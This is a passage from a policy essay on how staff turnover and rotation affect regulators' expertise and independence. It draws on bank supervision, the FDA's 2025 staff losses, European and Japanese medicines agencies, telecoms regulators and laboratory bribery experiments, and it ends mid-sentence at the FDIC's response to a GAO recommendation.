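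The Little Rock case does not isolate the effect of losing institutional memory, because the district lost staff as well as knowledge. Two supervisors could not have watched nearly 500 thrifts, however well they knew them. Other research also finds that the amount of supervision matters. In *Bank Supervision*, a review of that research, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) conclude that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, though economists agree less about its costs. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) estimate that average risk across all banks rose when the Federal Reserve moved supervisors' hours towards the largest banks after 2008. Although this move was planned and took place within one employer, it left the other banks with less supervision.

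The visiting supervisors of 1986 had no soft information about the district's thrifts, meaning what a supervisor learns from contact with a company that does not appear in its filings. Yet the growth in risk stopped when they came. This is the best evidence on what kind of knowledge was missing, because the visitors should have achieved much less if the main problem had been lost memory of particular thrifts.

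But the visitors knew how to supervise a thrift. The district had been able to hire since 1983 but could not train new staff quickly. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) points out that the district's other option was to poach examiners from another region or agency, which would only have moved the shortage. The case suggests that field tenure matters more than post tenure, at least in an emergency, because experienced supervisors could do useful work on thrifts they had never seen, while local trainees could not make up for the people who had left. This supports moving supervisors between districts more than between subjects.

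The evidence has limits. The visitors' numbers may have made up for their ignorance, since 250 people did in six weeks what a handful had been doing for two years. Thrifts may also have reacted to the threat of enforcement regardless of how much the visitors understood. Kandrac and Schlusche think that the visitors might have achieved more with soft information, and that the extra risk may have later declined because new staff gradually acquired such information. The examinations immediately stopped thrifts from adding risk, but they did not immediately undo the risks already taken.

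Little Rock lost more than three-quarters of its division at once, with no successors and no time for a handover, so the case does not show what ordinary rotation would do. Scheduled rotation could cause a similar loss only if it moved a whole team on the same date, which is a reason to stagger the dates. The case is much more relevant to agencies that relocate, merge or cut their budgets.

Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, the economists who studied state regulators, found no relationship between how many examiners a bank regulator had and how lenient it was. Kandrac and Schlusche note that this is in tension with their own result. The two findings are compatible if losing a few examiners has little effect and losing almost all of them has a large one, but neither study tests where the threshold lies.

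*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) suggests what is at stake when a supervisor loses experienced staff. It found that American supervisors foresaw most bank failures with high accuracy, and that stricter supervision during the 2008 crisis made troubled banks admit losses sooner and close faster. In the ninth district, by contrast, insolvent thrifts had been able to stay open. The thrift supervisors had a poor reputation at the time, and Kandrac and Schlusche argue that if losing even a weak supervisor did this much harm, modern ones should matter too.

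### What examiners learn from visits

A regulator can also lose contact with banks without losing any experienced staff. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied closures of American supervisors' field offices, which left examiners farther from the banks they oversaw. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found weaker oversight and more risk-taking by the banks. An earlier version of the closure study, which also covered office openings, linked greater distance to heavier borrowing and a higher probability of failure. Although closing an office is the employer's decision, some examiners may resign rather than commute, so the effects of distance and lost staff are hard to separate.

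Beyhaghi and colleagues studied the effect of distance more closely, using confidential ratings from 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 2005 and 2023. Examiners give each company an overall rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory). The researchers first predicted each rating from the company's previous rating and its published finances, which explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation. They then treated any gap between the actual and predicted rating as a sign of the examiner's private information or personal judgement.

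The average gap was 0.22 of a grade. Since ratings are whole numbers, at most 22 examinations in every hundred ended in a rating that differed from the prediction. Examiners departed from the prediction more often when they were in a better position to learn something new:

- Examiners based more than 50 miles away departed from it in about 3 fewer examinations per hundred than those within 25 miles.
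- Examinations done entirely from the office had about 3 fewer departures per hundred than those done at the bank.
- Distance and off-site work together cut departures by about 7 per hundred, a third of the total.
- Ratings of companies listed on the stock market were closer to the prediction by about a fifth of the average gap, probably because investors and analysts had already brought most of the relevant facts to light.

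Visits made the most difference at unlisted companies, about which outsiders know least. The Federal Reserve may send its nearest examiners to the most puzzling banks, so Beyhaghi and colleagues used companies that changed examiner to compare different examiners of the same bank. Nearby examiners still departed from the prediction more often. The effect of visits largely disappeared in this test, perhaps because banks seldom switched between visits and office examinations.

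When an examiner's rating differs from the predicted one, the examiner may have learned something or made a mistake. Beyhaghi and colleagues argue that these differences contain real information, since banks respond to them. After a rating one grade worse than predicted, a company's assets were 5.9 per cent lower and its capital ratio was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. But a poor rating can bring restrictions on dividends and mergers, so a bank has reason to shrink and hold more capital whether or not the examiner was right. Banks with lenient ratings later had more bad loans, by about 0.1 percentage points against an average of 1.3 per cent, when they should have had fewer if examiners had learned something reassuring. Some leniency probably reflected generosity, or encouraged banks to take more risk.

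Some bank examiners are stricter than others. Beyhaghi and colleagues measured how strict each examiner was with all the other banks she examined and used that to predict her rating of the next one. An examiner who had been a full grade stricter than expected elsewhere was about a quarter of a grade stricter with the next bank. If a bank passes from an examiner who is usually 0.4 of a grade lenient to one who is usually 0.4 strict, its rating will therefore be worse by 0.2 of a grade on average, or one full grade in every five such cases, even if the bank hasn't changed. Each new examiner makes a bank's ratings harder to compare over time, unless the agency's records show how strict each examiner tends to be. A change of examiner also ends a spell of unusual leniency, which is one reason to rotate examiners as a guard against capture.

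Examiners as a group were also stricter at some times than at others. Relative to the predictions, their ratings were most lenient during the 2008 crisis, when banks' finances were worsening quickly, and strictest in 2014. They were lenient again in the years before Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed in 2023. One possible reason is that fewer examiners remembered the last crisis. Lucca and colleagues found that newer recruits to bank regulation were leaving sooner than earlier ones had. But public pressure and stricter laws after 2008 could explain the same cycle without any change of staff. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare examiners who had worked through the crisis with colleagues of similar ability who had joined afterwards.

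## Staff turnover in medicines and telecoms regulators

In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost staff for reasons that, like the thrift supervisors' move to Dallas, had little to do with staff performance. Its two centres that review medicines shrank by almost a fifth in a year. The agency publishes detailed figures on how quickly it works, so its performance before and after the losses can be compared. This test is weaker than the one in banking, because the FDA's leaders, policies and hiring rules changed in the same months and there is no unaffected half of the agency to compare it with.

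### What a drug reviewer does

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States sends the FDA its laboratory and clinical trial results and a description of how it makes the product. The agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If the active ingredient is new, it then aims to rule on the application within ten months, or six for a priority drug. It accepted these deadlines in return for industry fees that help fund the reviews, and it promises to meet each of them at least 90 per cent of the time.

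Several specialists review each application. The FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report* lists chemistry, pharmacology, medicine, biopharmaceutics (how the body takes up the drug) and statistics as the technical viewpoints the data must cover. Much of the work is checking whether the company's conclusions follow from its results.

Suppose 200 patients take a new drug and 200 take a placebo. Of the 160 who finish the drug course, 56 (35 per cent) improve. Of the 190 who finish the placebo, 50 (26 per cent) improve. The company reports a benefit of 9 points. But 40 people stop taking the drug, perhaps because it makes them ill, and only 10 stop taking the placebo. If the reviewer counts every dropout as a failure, the rates become 28 and 25 per cent and the benefit shrinks to 3 points.

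A trained statistician could spot a problem with patient dropouts in a drug trial during her first week at the FDA. She would need longer to learn how the agency handled dropouts in trials of earlier drugs for the same disease, which trial sites have sent in doubtful data, and what a colleague told the company three years ago about the trial's design. Companies consult the FDA throughout a drug's development, which often takes most of a decade, so a reviewer who moved every two or three years would rarely follow a drug from start to finish.

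A new reviewer also has to learn how to request more information from companies. When reviewers query a company's manufacturing data, the FDA expects them to state what the company provided, what is wrong with it, what they need and why they need it. A beginner can follow that format on her first day, but she can't state well what she needs and why until she knows which gaps in the data matter.

### The 2025 cuts

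The Trump administration dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, as part of a cut of about 10,000 posts across the health department. Two months earlier it had dismissed about 1,000 others or offered them retirement. The department said that the April layoffs would not affect drug reviewers. Many people left anyway, some by retiring early. The FDA's *Net Hiring Data (FY 2023-2027)* gives net hiring for each of the two centres, which are added together here. The American fiscal year runs from October to September.

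| Period | Staff at start | Joined | Left | Staff at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 6,718 | 803 | 468 | 7,053 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 7,053 | 723 | 359 | 7,417 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 7,417 | 227 | 1,544 | 6,100 |
| October to December 2025 | 6,100 | 55 | 145 | 6,010 |

About 5 per cent of the staff left in fiscal year 2024, and 21 per cent left the next year. Departures then slowed, but the pace in the last three months of 2025 was still equivalent to more than 9 per cent a year. These figures cover administrative staff as well as reviewers, and include moves to other parts of the FDA.

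More than half of the recorded losses came in July to September 2025, but many of those people had stopped work earlier. Steven Grossman, a consultant who writes about the FDA, explains in Eglovitch (2025), *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*, that the dates are when retirements and layoffs formally took effect. He calculates that the remaining staff would have to be 20 per cent more productive to get as much done as a year earlier, a gain he thinks would take several years, if it is possible at all.

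The number of departures does not measure how much experience was lost. David Kessler, who led the FDA in the 1990s, told Congress in April 2025 that the agency had lost "1,000 person-years of expertise in a few weeks" (Serebrov, 2025, *Loss of experience at US FDA raises concerns as impacts felt*). Spread over the 4,500 people affected, that would be less than three months each. The figure makes sense only if it counts just the most senior staff, since fifty people with twenty years' service would account for all of it. Other reports suggest that the losses were heaviest at that level. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reported that many department managers with decades of experience had taken early retirement. Janet Woodcock, a former deputy commissioner, and Richard Pazdur, who had run the drug centre, said that the agency was short of expertise (Precision Medicine Online, *Former FDA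 Officials Express Concerns Around Remaining Expertise, Political Influence at Agency*).

Turnover was fastest among the FDA's senior leaders. Five people directed the drug centre in 2025, and only three veterans remained in the agency's senior ranks, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026). The FDA's *PDUFA/BsUFA Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025), with data up to January 2025, had listed succession planning for senior leaders as a personnel improvement. Marty Makary, the commissioner, resigned in 2026. In November the agency appeared to have shelved the fast-review programme he had started, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. By 1 December Sara Brenner was to serve as acting commissioner for a second time. Some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of the president's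 term, according to Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

Replacing the staff has been slow. A government-wide hiring pause stopped the FDA from advertising posts to outsiders, and the agency filled only 17 of the 44 posts planned for fiscal year 2025 under its agreement with industry. By the end of December 2025 it had filled none of the 15 planned for fiscal year 2026 (FDA, *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*). In November 2025 the agency announced 1,050 vacancies for reviewers, inspectors and others (Fierce Biotech, *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*). A year later it still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

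Even a successful recruitment drive would take time to help. If 1,000 recruits each need two years to become fully competent, and learn at a steady rate, they will do the work of about 250 experienced people in their first year and 750 in their second. Their colleagues will also have to spend time teaching them, and the managers who took early retirement would have been among the best teachers.

### Deadlines and approvals

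Earlier research gives reason to expect that turnover slows reviews. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of that research, cites one study that found extra staff sped up FDA reviews after 1992 and another that found a heavier workload slowed them. Both studies concern the amount of labour available, not staff experience.

The FDA's own figures show little slowing. According to its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, the agency met all ten of its review goals for applications and other submissions received in fiscal year 2024. Some of those decisions were due well after the April dismissals. For example, if a standard application for a drug with a new ingredient arrived in September 2024, the decision was due in September 2025.

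By the end of September, the FDA was meeting eight of the ten goals for submissions that arrived in fiscal year 2025. In the other two categories, it had missed one deadline out of seven and one out of six, which was enough to bring each rate below 90 per cent. These results are also very early, because the FDA had decided only 4 of the 30 standard applications for drugs with new ingredients. The rest would go through most of their review with the smaller staff.

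Analysts at the investment bank RBC Capital Markets found more trouble in the decisions that investors follow. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* reports that the FDA missed 11 per cent of its deadlines from July to September 2025, up from an average of 4 per cent. The approval rate fell from about 87 to 73 per cent, and 15 per cent of decisions were "complete response letters", which tell a company why the FDA will not approve its drug yet. The shares for approvals, complete response letters and missed deadlines that quarter add up to almost 100 per cent, so a late decision apparently counts as a failure to approve. If so, lateness accounts for about half of the 14-point fall in the approval rate, and more frequent rejections for the rest.

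Rejections may have increased because new leaders changed the agency's standards. BioSpace attributes some surprise rejections to reversals of earlier guidance. A rejection also counts as a decision under a deadline, so a hurried reviewer can meet her target by rejecting an application and asking for more data.

RBC also calculated that 78 per cent of approvals in the second half of 2025 came on time, down from the usual 85 to 90 per cent, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* by The FDA Group, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions. The same article summarises a more reassuring analysis by Endpoints News, which found that only two of the 53 new drugs and biological products the FDA approved in 2025 took more than 12 months after the agency accepted the application. The FDA had extended both reviews to look at new data.

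The Endpoints analysis covers only approved products, so it leaves out drugs whose reviews were still overdue at the end of December, where delays caused by the cuts would show up first. The number of approvals is a little less affected by this problem. The drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* (2026), against an average of 48 over the previous four years. In the six months to March 2026, the FDA approved 59 drug and biological applications of all kinds and received 90 new ones. It had received 157 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, so the smaller staff did not have less work.

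Staff losses had a more visible effect on work without a review deadline. The FDA postponed a public workshop on drug manufacturing from May to September 2025 because the speakers and policy staff had been laid off or had left. It also missed the publication date for an outside report on its hiring and retention, citing unexpected staff departures. Neither delay harmed a patient, but agencies use guidance and workshops to pass on what they have learned to companies and new staff.

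### Advice to companies

The FDA also advises companies while they are still developing a drug. It agrees on trial designs with them, answers written questions and decides whether a company can resume a trial that the agency has halted for safety reasons. In fiscal year 2025 companies requested about 5,200 meetings, 5 per cent more than the year before. The agency has a time limit for each kind of response.

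| Task | Time limit | On time, fiscal year 2024 | On time, fiscal year 2025 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings about stalled projects | 30 days | 79% | 79% |
| Meetings at the end of a trial phase | 70 days | 83% | 91% |
| First meetings about very new kinds of product | 75 days | 97% | 84% |
| Written answers at development milestones | 60 days | 89% | 85% |
| Written answers to other questions | 75 days | 90% | 88% |
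| Replies about halted trials | 30 days | 91% | 89% |
| Comments on plans to test whether people can use a product correctly | 60 days | 72% | 86% |

The changes go in both directions and most are small. The FDA says that losing staff made it miss its target for the last task in the table, although its record on that task improved by 14 points. The largest fall was in on-time first meetings about very new products, where 10 of 63 were late, compared with 2 of 63 the year before. The sample is small, but lost experience could plausibly have an effect here, because less experienced reviewers have few earlier cases to follow.

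The table shows when the FDA answered, but companies care at least as much about whether the answer was right. In *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), company leaders, consultants and lawyers told the trade publication BioCentury that the departures of experienced managers, reviewers and administrative staff were slowing contact with the agency and worsening its advice on early and mid-stage projects. Small biotechnology firms suffered most. Eight leaders with products in trials made this complaint, most sources insisted on anonymity, and people whose projects had gone badly may have been more willing to talk. But their account is consistent with the official figures, which would not show a decline in the quality of advice given on time.

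The harm from poor advice also takes years to appear. If a reviewer accepts a weak trial design in 2025, the company may run the trial until 2028 and learn in 2029 that the result is not good enough. Steady approval times in 2025 and 2026 mostly reflect trials that companies designed and advice that the FDA gave before the staff cuts.

### The European agency's move to Amsterdam

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had more than a year to prepare for its losses. Britain's vote to leave the European Union forced the agency to leave London. In November 2017, when it had about 900 staff, the other member states chose Amsterdam, and the agency moved there in March 2019. In the year before the move, it expected to lose about 30 per cent of its staff. That forecast is considerably larger than the share of staff who left the FDA's two centres in 2025.

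The agency ranked its tasks and gave up the least urgent first. It protected the assessment of new medicines and the monitoring of those already on sale. It cut back its work on scientific guidelines, expert group meetings and international cooperation, and in 2018 it suspended publication of the clinical data behind its decisions. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines in 2020, but did not resume publishing data for new medicines in general until September 2023. By that measure recovery took about five years, though the pandemic, which began within a year of the move, must account for part of the delay.

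The EMA also lost less expertise than the FDA would have if the same percentage of its staff had left. The EMA's own staff mainly coordinate, and the member states' medicines agencies supply most of the scientists who assess applications. When an official stayed in London rather than move to Amsterdam, the EMA lost her knowledge of procedure and past cases, but it could still draw on the knowledge of assessors in Stockholm or Madrid.

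Before moving from London to Amsterdam, the European Medicines Agency reassigned more than 370 medicines from British assessors, who were leaving the system, to assessors in other countries. This amounted to a scheduled rotation with a handover, because the new assessors were already trained in the field, each medicine had a written file, and everyone knew the date in advance. The FDA had none of these advantages when its managers left in 2025.

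### Permanent reviewers and ministry officials in Japan

Japan puts specialists and generalists in different organisations. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, set up in 2004, reviews drug applications, and the health minister formally grants approval. Most of the agency's reviewers are permanent employees with scientific training, who can spend a career on medicines. Officials from the health ministry also fill some posts, including senior ones, for a few years before returning to the ministry.

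Under this arrangement, rotation mainly affects the people who deal with the ministry. A visiting official knows whom to call there and what the minister will accept, while her permanent colleagues know the drugs. The nuclear regulator before Fukushima had no such division, since its rotating officials were themselves responsible for regulating the plants. If the best posts go to visitors, the agency may still find it harder to keep ambitious reviewers.

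The agency had about 250 staff when it opened and has since grown to more than 900, funded largely by industry fees. Over the same period, the typical time to approve a new drug fell from more than a year and a half to about a year. Japanese patients had previously waited much longer than Americans for the same medicines, partly because of slow reviews, and the shorter reviews removed much of that part of the delay.

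This improvement fits the American finding that more staff make reviews faster. It is weaker evidence for permanent posts, because in the same years the agency grew, raised its fees, set targets and gave companies more advice before they applied. A fast-growing agency also has many new staff, so the improvement suggests that a regulator can absorb many newcomers if they arrive steadily and stay.

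### Telecoms engineers

A telecoms regulator decides who may use which radio frequencies and at what power, and in many countries what a dominant operator may charge its rivals. Its engineers check companies' evidence much as a drug reviewer does. Suppose an operator wants to put transmitters near existing receivers and says that 1 kilometre is a safe distance. In open space, a signal's strength falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. If the receivers can tolerate only a quarter of the interference the operator assumed, the safe distance is 2 kilometres, and the area to be kept clear around each receiver is four times as large. The operator will rarely point out the error, and an administrator without an engineer to consult may never learn of it.

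Critics of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have long complained that it employs too few engineers relative to lawyers. The agency has tried to bring in new engineers through an honours programme for recent graduates. These recruits may know current radio technology better than colleagues who trained thirty years ago, but they do not know the history of a particular interference dispute, and an agency that hires only junior staff needs enough older engineers to teach it to them. The FCC hires people for specific jobs, so engineers who stay can spend their careers on radio.

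Marcus and Marcus counted about 500 people in the headquarters divisions of Japan's communications ministry that dealt with communications policy in the late 1990s, compared with about 1,000 in the corresponding FCC offices. The gap was much smaller than in nuclear power. But only about a third of the career officials who joined the ministry's headquarters each year had technical training, and not all of those had studied communications.

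The ministry got much of its expertise from employees seconded by NTT and KDD, the dominant companies for domestic and international calls. These two firms had the largest stake in the ministry's decisions, and they probably went on paying the employees they seconded. The seconded employees seemed to do everything that officials did, including advising on licences and seeing competitors' confidential bids. Marcus and Marcus mention several reported leaks.

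The frequent moves also made it hard to follow a policy over time. A foreign official could expect a new Japanese counterpart every two or three years. The ministry's advisory committees met largely in private and did not have to keep minutes, so the reasons for a decision could be hard to trace.

Marcus and Marcus proposed hiring more people with technical backgrounds, sharply limiting staff loans from companies and, instead of ending rotation, moving staff mostly among related technical posts. They were right to expect little change from the reorganisation of ministries then under discussion. Japan merged the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications into a larger ministry in 2001, and it still has no independent telecoms regulator.

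In India, the conflict of interest arises within the government. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, set up in 1997, recommends how the government should sell spectrum and at what starting price, and the Department of Telecommunications decides. Many of the authority's officials are on loan from that department, which also oversees the state-owned operator BSNL. They bring field knowledge that the authority would struggle to hire. But an official who will return to the department in three years has a reason not to embarrass it, and she will take back what she has learned about the regulator's cases. Unlike the NTT employees in Tokyo, she has no private employer, so a rule on moves between regulators and private companies would not cover her.

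None of this evidence measures how turnover affects spectrum or pricing decisions. The Japanese account does not compare decisions made by long-serving officials with those made by newcomers. That comparison would be hard to make for spectrum, because a country holds few large auctions and no two are alike.

Price reviews offer a better chance to measure the effect of turnover. A regulator that caps a telecoms operator's charges has to estimate the operator's costs for the next few years. If it allows 100 and the operator spends 85, customers have overpaid by up to 15. Researchers could test whether that gap is wider when the regulator has recently lost the staff who did the previous review. They would have to allow for real savings, which price caps are partly meant to encourage, and find cases where something outside the regulator caused the staff to leave.

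### Deadlines, files and hidden losses

Medicines regulators have some protection against turnover that telecoms regulators often lack. Specialists in five or more fields work on each application, so an agency seldom loses everyone who understands a drug at the same time. The FDA must send a company the minutes of their meeting within 30 days, and it did so on time for 94 per cent of the meetings requested in fiscal year 2024. A new reviewer can therefore read what her predecessor promised, and the company has an incentive to show her the minutes when they support its case. In the Japanese communications ministry, by contrast, a newcomer might have found no record of how her predecessors had reached a decision. Evidence from these two sectors is not enough to determine how far such records can replace experienced staff.

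Deadlines also help when staff are short, because managers can see which decisions are due next and move people to them. Companies that paid for a timely answer will complain if it is late, and so will their investors. A spectrum regulator without such deadlines may let a difficult interference case wait until someone who understands it arrives, and few people outside the industry will notice.

But deadlines protect only the work they cover. In 2019 the EMA kept assessing medicines but gave up guidelines and data publication, and in 2025 the FDA kept most of its review dates while workshops and reports slipped. A regulator that is losing staff can have excellent review times for several years while it writes less guidance, trains fewer people and gives companies more cautious or less consistent advice. Judging the harm from staff losses therefore also requires knowing how many drugs fail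 late in development after following the agency's advice, and how often the agency has to restrict or withdraw a medicine it has approved. For the FDA's 2025 losses, those figures will not exist until about the end of the decade.

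## Whether rotation keeps regulators independent

A regulator loses some expertise when it rotates its officials, and that loss is hard to justify if officials who move are as easy to capture as officials who stay. Direct tests are rare because officials who favour a company hide it. The evidence comes from laboratory games, American banks that two agencies examine in turn, and Japan's nuclear regulators.

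### Bribery games in the laboratory

In June 1998 the German federal government told its departments to rotate staff regularly in posts exposed to corruption. The effect would have been hard to measure, because bribes are hard to count and governments usually adopt such measures just after a scandal, when officials are being careful anyway. Abbink (1999) tested the idea on students at the University of Bonn in *Staff Rotation*. He published the results in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

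Each student played either a firm or an official for thirty rounds, and the instructions did not mention bribery. In each round the firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and paid 2 talers for making an offer. If the official accepted, she received three times the sum. She then chose between an honest decision, which gave both players 36 talers, and a harmful one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose everything they had earned and drop out.

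The harmful decision always costs the official 6 talers, so an official who cares only about money will never choose it, and a firm that expects this will never pay her. But if the firm pays 6 talers and the official chooses the harmful decision in return, both finish the round with 48 talers instead of 36, so the firm will pay only if it trusts her to do so.

In an earlier run of the game, 18 pairs stayed together for all thirty rounds. In Abbink's version, a computer randomly re-paired 54 students each round, and nobody knew whom they were playing.

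| Average over the thirty rounds | Same pair throughout | New pairing each round |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Officials choosing the harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Extra bribe offered in the round after a favour | 3.43 | 1.20 |
| Earnings per player, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

In Abbink's experiment, rotation cut bribes by 44 per cent and harmful decisions by 67 per cent, partly because officials who received an offer returned the favour less often when they expected to deal with someone else next time. Some corruption remained, with about one official in seven still making the harmful decision in any given round. Abbink had noted beforehand that bribery can occur without repeated dealings, since cities had bribed members of the International Olympic Committee over a single vote.

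Later experiments mostly confirm the effect on officials, but their results for firms differ. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour when a stranger bribed them, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

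Rotation in real agencies is much weaker than in Abbink's experiment, where students changed partners after every decision. An examiner who inspects a bank once a year and moves after five years deals with the same managers five times. The students also needed no skill to tell the honest decision from the harmful one, so rotation could not make them worse at the job. Abbink says the data provide no evidence about the drawbacks of rotation, including the need for training and officials' weaker grasp of their current work.

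The game also covers only one kind of capture, an exchange of favours between two people who may not meet again. A supervisor can come to serve a bank's interests without receiving anything, because she likes its managers, has only their account of the market, or works for an agency whose budget depends on keeping them content. Rotating supervisors does little about the budget problem.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

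American bank supervision provides evidence from outside the laboratory, although it rotates agencies rather than individual examiners. State-chartered banks have both a state regulator and a federal one, which is the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. A 1994 law removed the need for both regulators to examine a bank in the same year. Since then, state and federal examiners have taken turns at most of these banks, with an exam every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

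*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012 working paper; journal article 2014) uses this schedule to compare the two kinds of regulator at the same bank. Such a comparison usually proves little, because a bank that plans to take risks can choose a charter with a gentler supervisor. Here the schedule determined which regulator examined the bank next. The data cover examinations from 1996 to early 2011, and the outcome is the bank's rating on the usual scale of 1 to 5, which combines scores for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

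| Banks examined in turn by | Downgrades that came from the federal regulator | Upgrades that came from the federal regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve and a state | 76% | 43% |
| The FDIC and a state | 65% | 58% |

The Federal Reserve issued about three downgrades for every one issued by a state regulator, and the FDIC issued nearly two. Federal examiners gave worse scores on all six parts of the rating. A 2013 draft by Agarwal and colleagues reports that the gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

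After a federal examination, banks reported more capital, lower profits and more overdue loans, mostly on property, and they set aside more money for losses. The changes were small because each regulator had the bank for only a year or so. Some banks also began to adjust one or two quarters before the federal examiners were due. Under a fixed schedule, banks know when the stricter examiner is coming, and they would also know when an individual official was due to be replaced if that date were fixed.

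Leniency appears to have done harm. States whose regulators were most lenient compared with federal regulators had more bank failures and more banks close to failure. In the 2013 draft, more banks in those states also failed to repay government aid from the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker than comparing ratings of the same bank, because states differ in other ways.

State regulators disputed the findings. Their professional association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, sent the four economists a formal reply in March 2012 (CSBS 2012). An article reposted on the website of Sumit Agarwal, one of the four, reports that some state regulators objected to the data and to the involvement of two economists who worked for Federal Reserve banks. Those affiliations are a fair reason to read the paper closely, but the downgrade figures are simple counts, and the same gap appears at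 banks that the Federal Reserve does not examine. A tougher rating is not necessarily more accurate, but the higher failure rates in lenient states are the main evidence that the federal examiners were right.

The economists' explanation changed between drafts. In the 2012 draft, they found suggestive signs of capture. Banks paid examination fees only to the state, larger banks paid more, and the gap between state and federal downgrades widened with the size of the bank. In the 2013 draft, they put more weight on the local economy. State regulators were most lenient where unemployment was high, and they also had less money and less skilled staff. The economists found no support for the idea that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there.

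If that explanation is right, rotating individual state examiners would have changed little, because a new examiner would have worked in the same depressed county, for the same agency, on the same budget. An examiner from an organisation with different interests did make a difference.

Before the 1994 law took effect, a bank could face both regulators in every period. The 2013 draft also found that alternation was significantly more lenient than constant supervision by the tougher regulator. It rejects the idea that alternation might still be sensible as a quick check by one regulator followed by a thorough examination by the other. Its reasons are that state regulators partly reversed federal downgrades by upgrading more often, and that they were most lenient in bad times, when a thorough examination mattered most.

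### Rotation rules for American bank examiners

American regulators have mostly relied on the simpler remedy of moving staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted its present rotation rule after critics accused it of missing large trading losses at JPMorgan and money-laundering violations at HSBC (Hamilton 2014, *OCC to Rotate On-Site Examiners at Biggest U.S. Banks*). Its head, Thomas Curry, invited a small team of current and former supervisors, chiefly from Australia, Canada and Singapore, to review its work.

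The team's report, published by the OCC (2013), found that many examiners were near retirement and recommended moving examination teams out of the banks' own buildings into shared offices. Wall Street on Parade's *Examinations of Wall Street’s Biggest Banks Come Under Foreign Microscopes* (2014) quotes the report's warning that examiners who spend many years at one institution "may get stale". The evidence for this warning was thin, since the team spent little more than a week on site and said its review was too brief to analyze any one area in depth.

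In its response, the OCC (2014) undertook to move large-bank examiners to another large bank every five years. Two features limit the damage to expertise:

- The rule applies only in cities with several large banks, so an examiner changes bank without changing city or subject.
- The agency said that, where possible, it would stagger the departure of the chief examiner at each bank and those of the senior examiners under her.

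The OCC also planned to expand from 21 people to 100 its group of specialists who compare the same risk across many banks, partly by using examiners it was moving out of individual banks. These specialists can see whether one bank's explanation is out of line with its rivals', which is hard for an examiner who has spent ten years at one bank. But the OCC may lose some of what examiners learn from visits when it moves them out of the banks.

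Other agencies have similar limits for their lead examiners, but they disagree about who counts as one.

| Regulator | Who has to move | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | Chief examiners of large banks, and other large-bank examiners in cities with several such banks | 5 years |
| Federal Reserve | The main contact for each large bank | Generally 5 years |
| FDIC | Chief examiners of large banks | 5 years |
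| FDIC | Chief examiners of small banks | Two examinations in a row |
| FDIC | Case managers | None |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Main contacts and field managers | 5 years, since September 2023 |

The consumer bureau adopted its five-year rotation limit during an audit by the inspector general for the Federal Reserve and the bureau. The resulting report, *The CFPB Can Enhance Certain Practices to Mitigate the Risk of Conflicts* (2024), found that the bureau had written rotation rules for only three of the large companies it supervised. One official said that rotation happened naturally at the others as needs and staff changed. Even the regional offices that listed who examined which company did not record when each assignment started and ended, so nobody could reliably tell who had stayed too long. The bureau promised a tracking tool by June 2024. The inspector general inferred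 a risk from the missing rule but did not find that any examiner had been captured. The report also compared the bureau with other regulators, whose own rules nobody has shown to work.

### The dispute over FDIC case managers

The last gap in the table was debated publicly after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. In November 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on how banking regulators follow up on the problems they find. The report recommended that the FDIC consider rotating the case managers for the largest banks it supervises.

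An FDIC case manager works in a regional office, reviews examiners' draft reports, and is the agency's main contact with the bank. The GAO argued that someone with that much influence over the outcome may grow close to a bank's management after many years with the same bank. Examiners at two banks told the auditors that some case managers seemed biased or held informal, possibly improper meetings with a bank. Several said managers had overruled their findings without consulting them or giving adequate support. The auditors had chosen the banks and did not claim that they were typical.

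The FDIC refused. Its letter, signed by Doreen Eberley, who ran its supervision division, gave several reasons:

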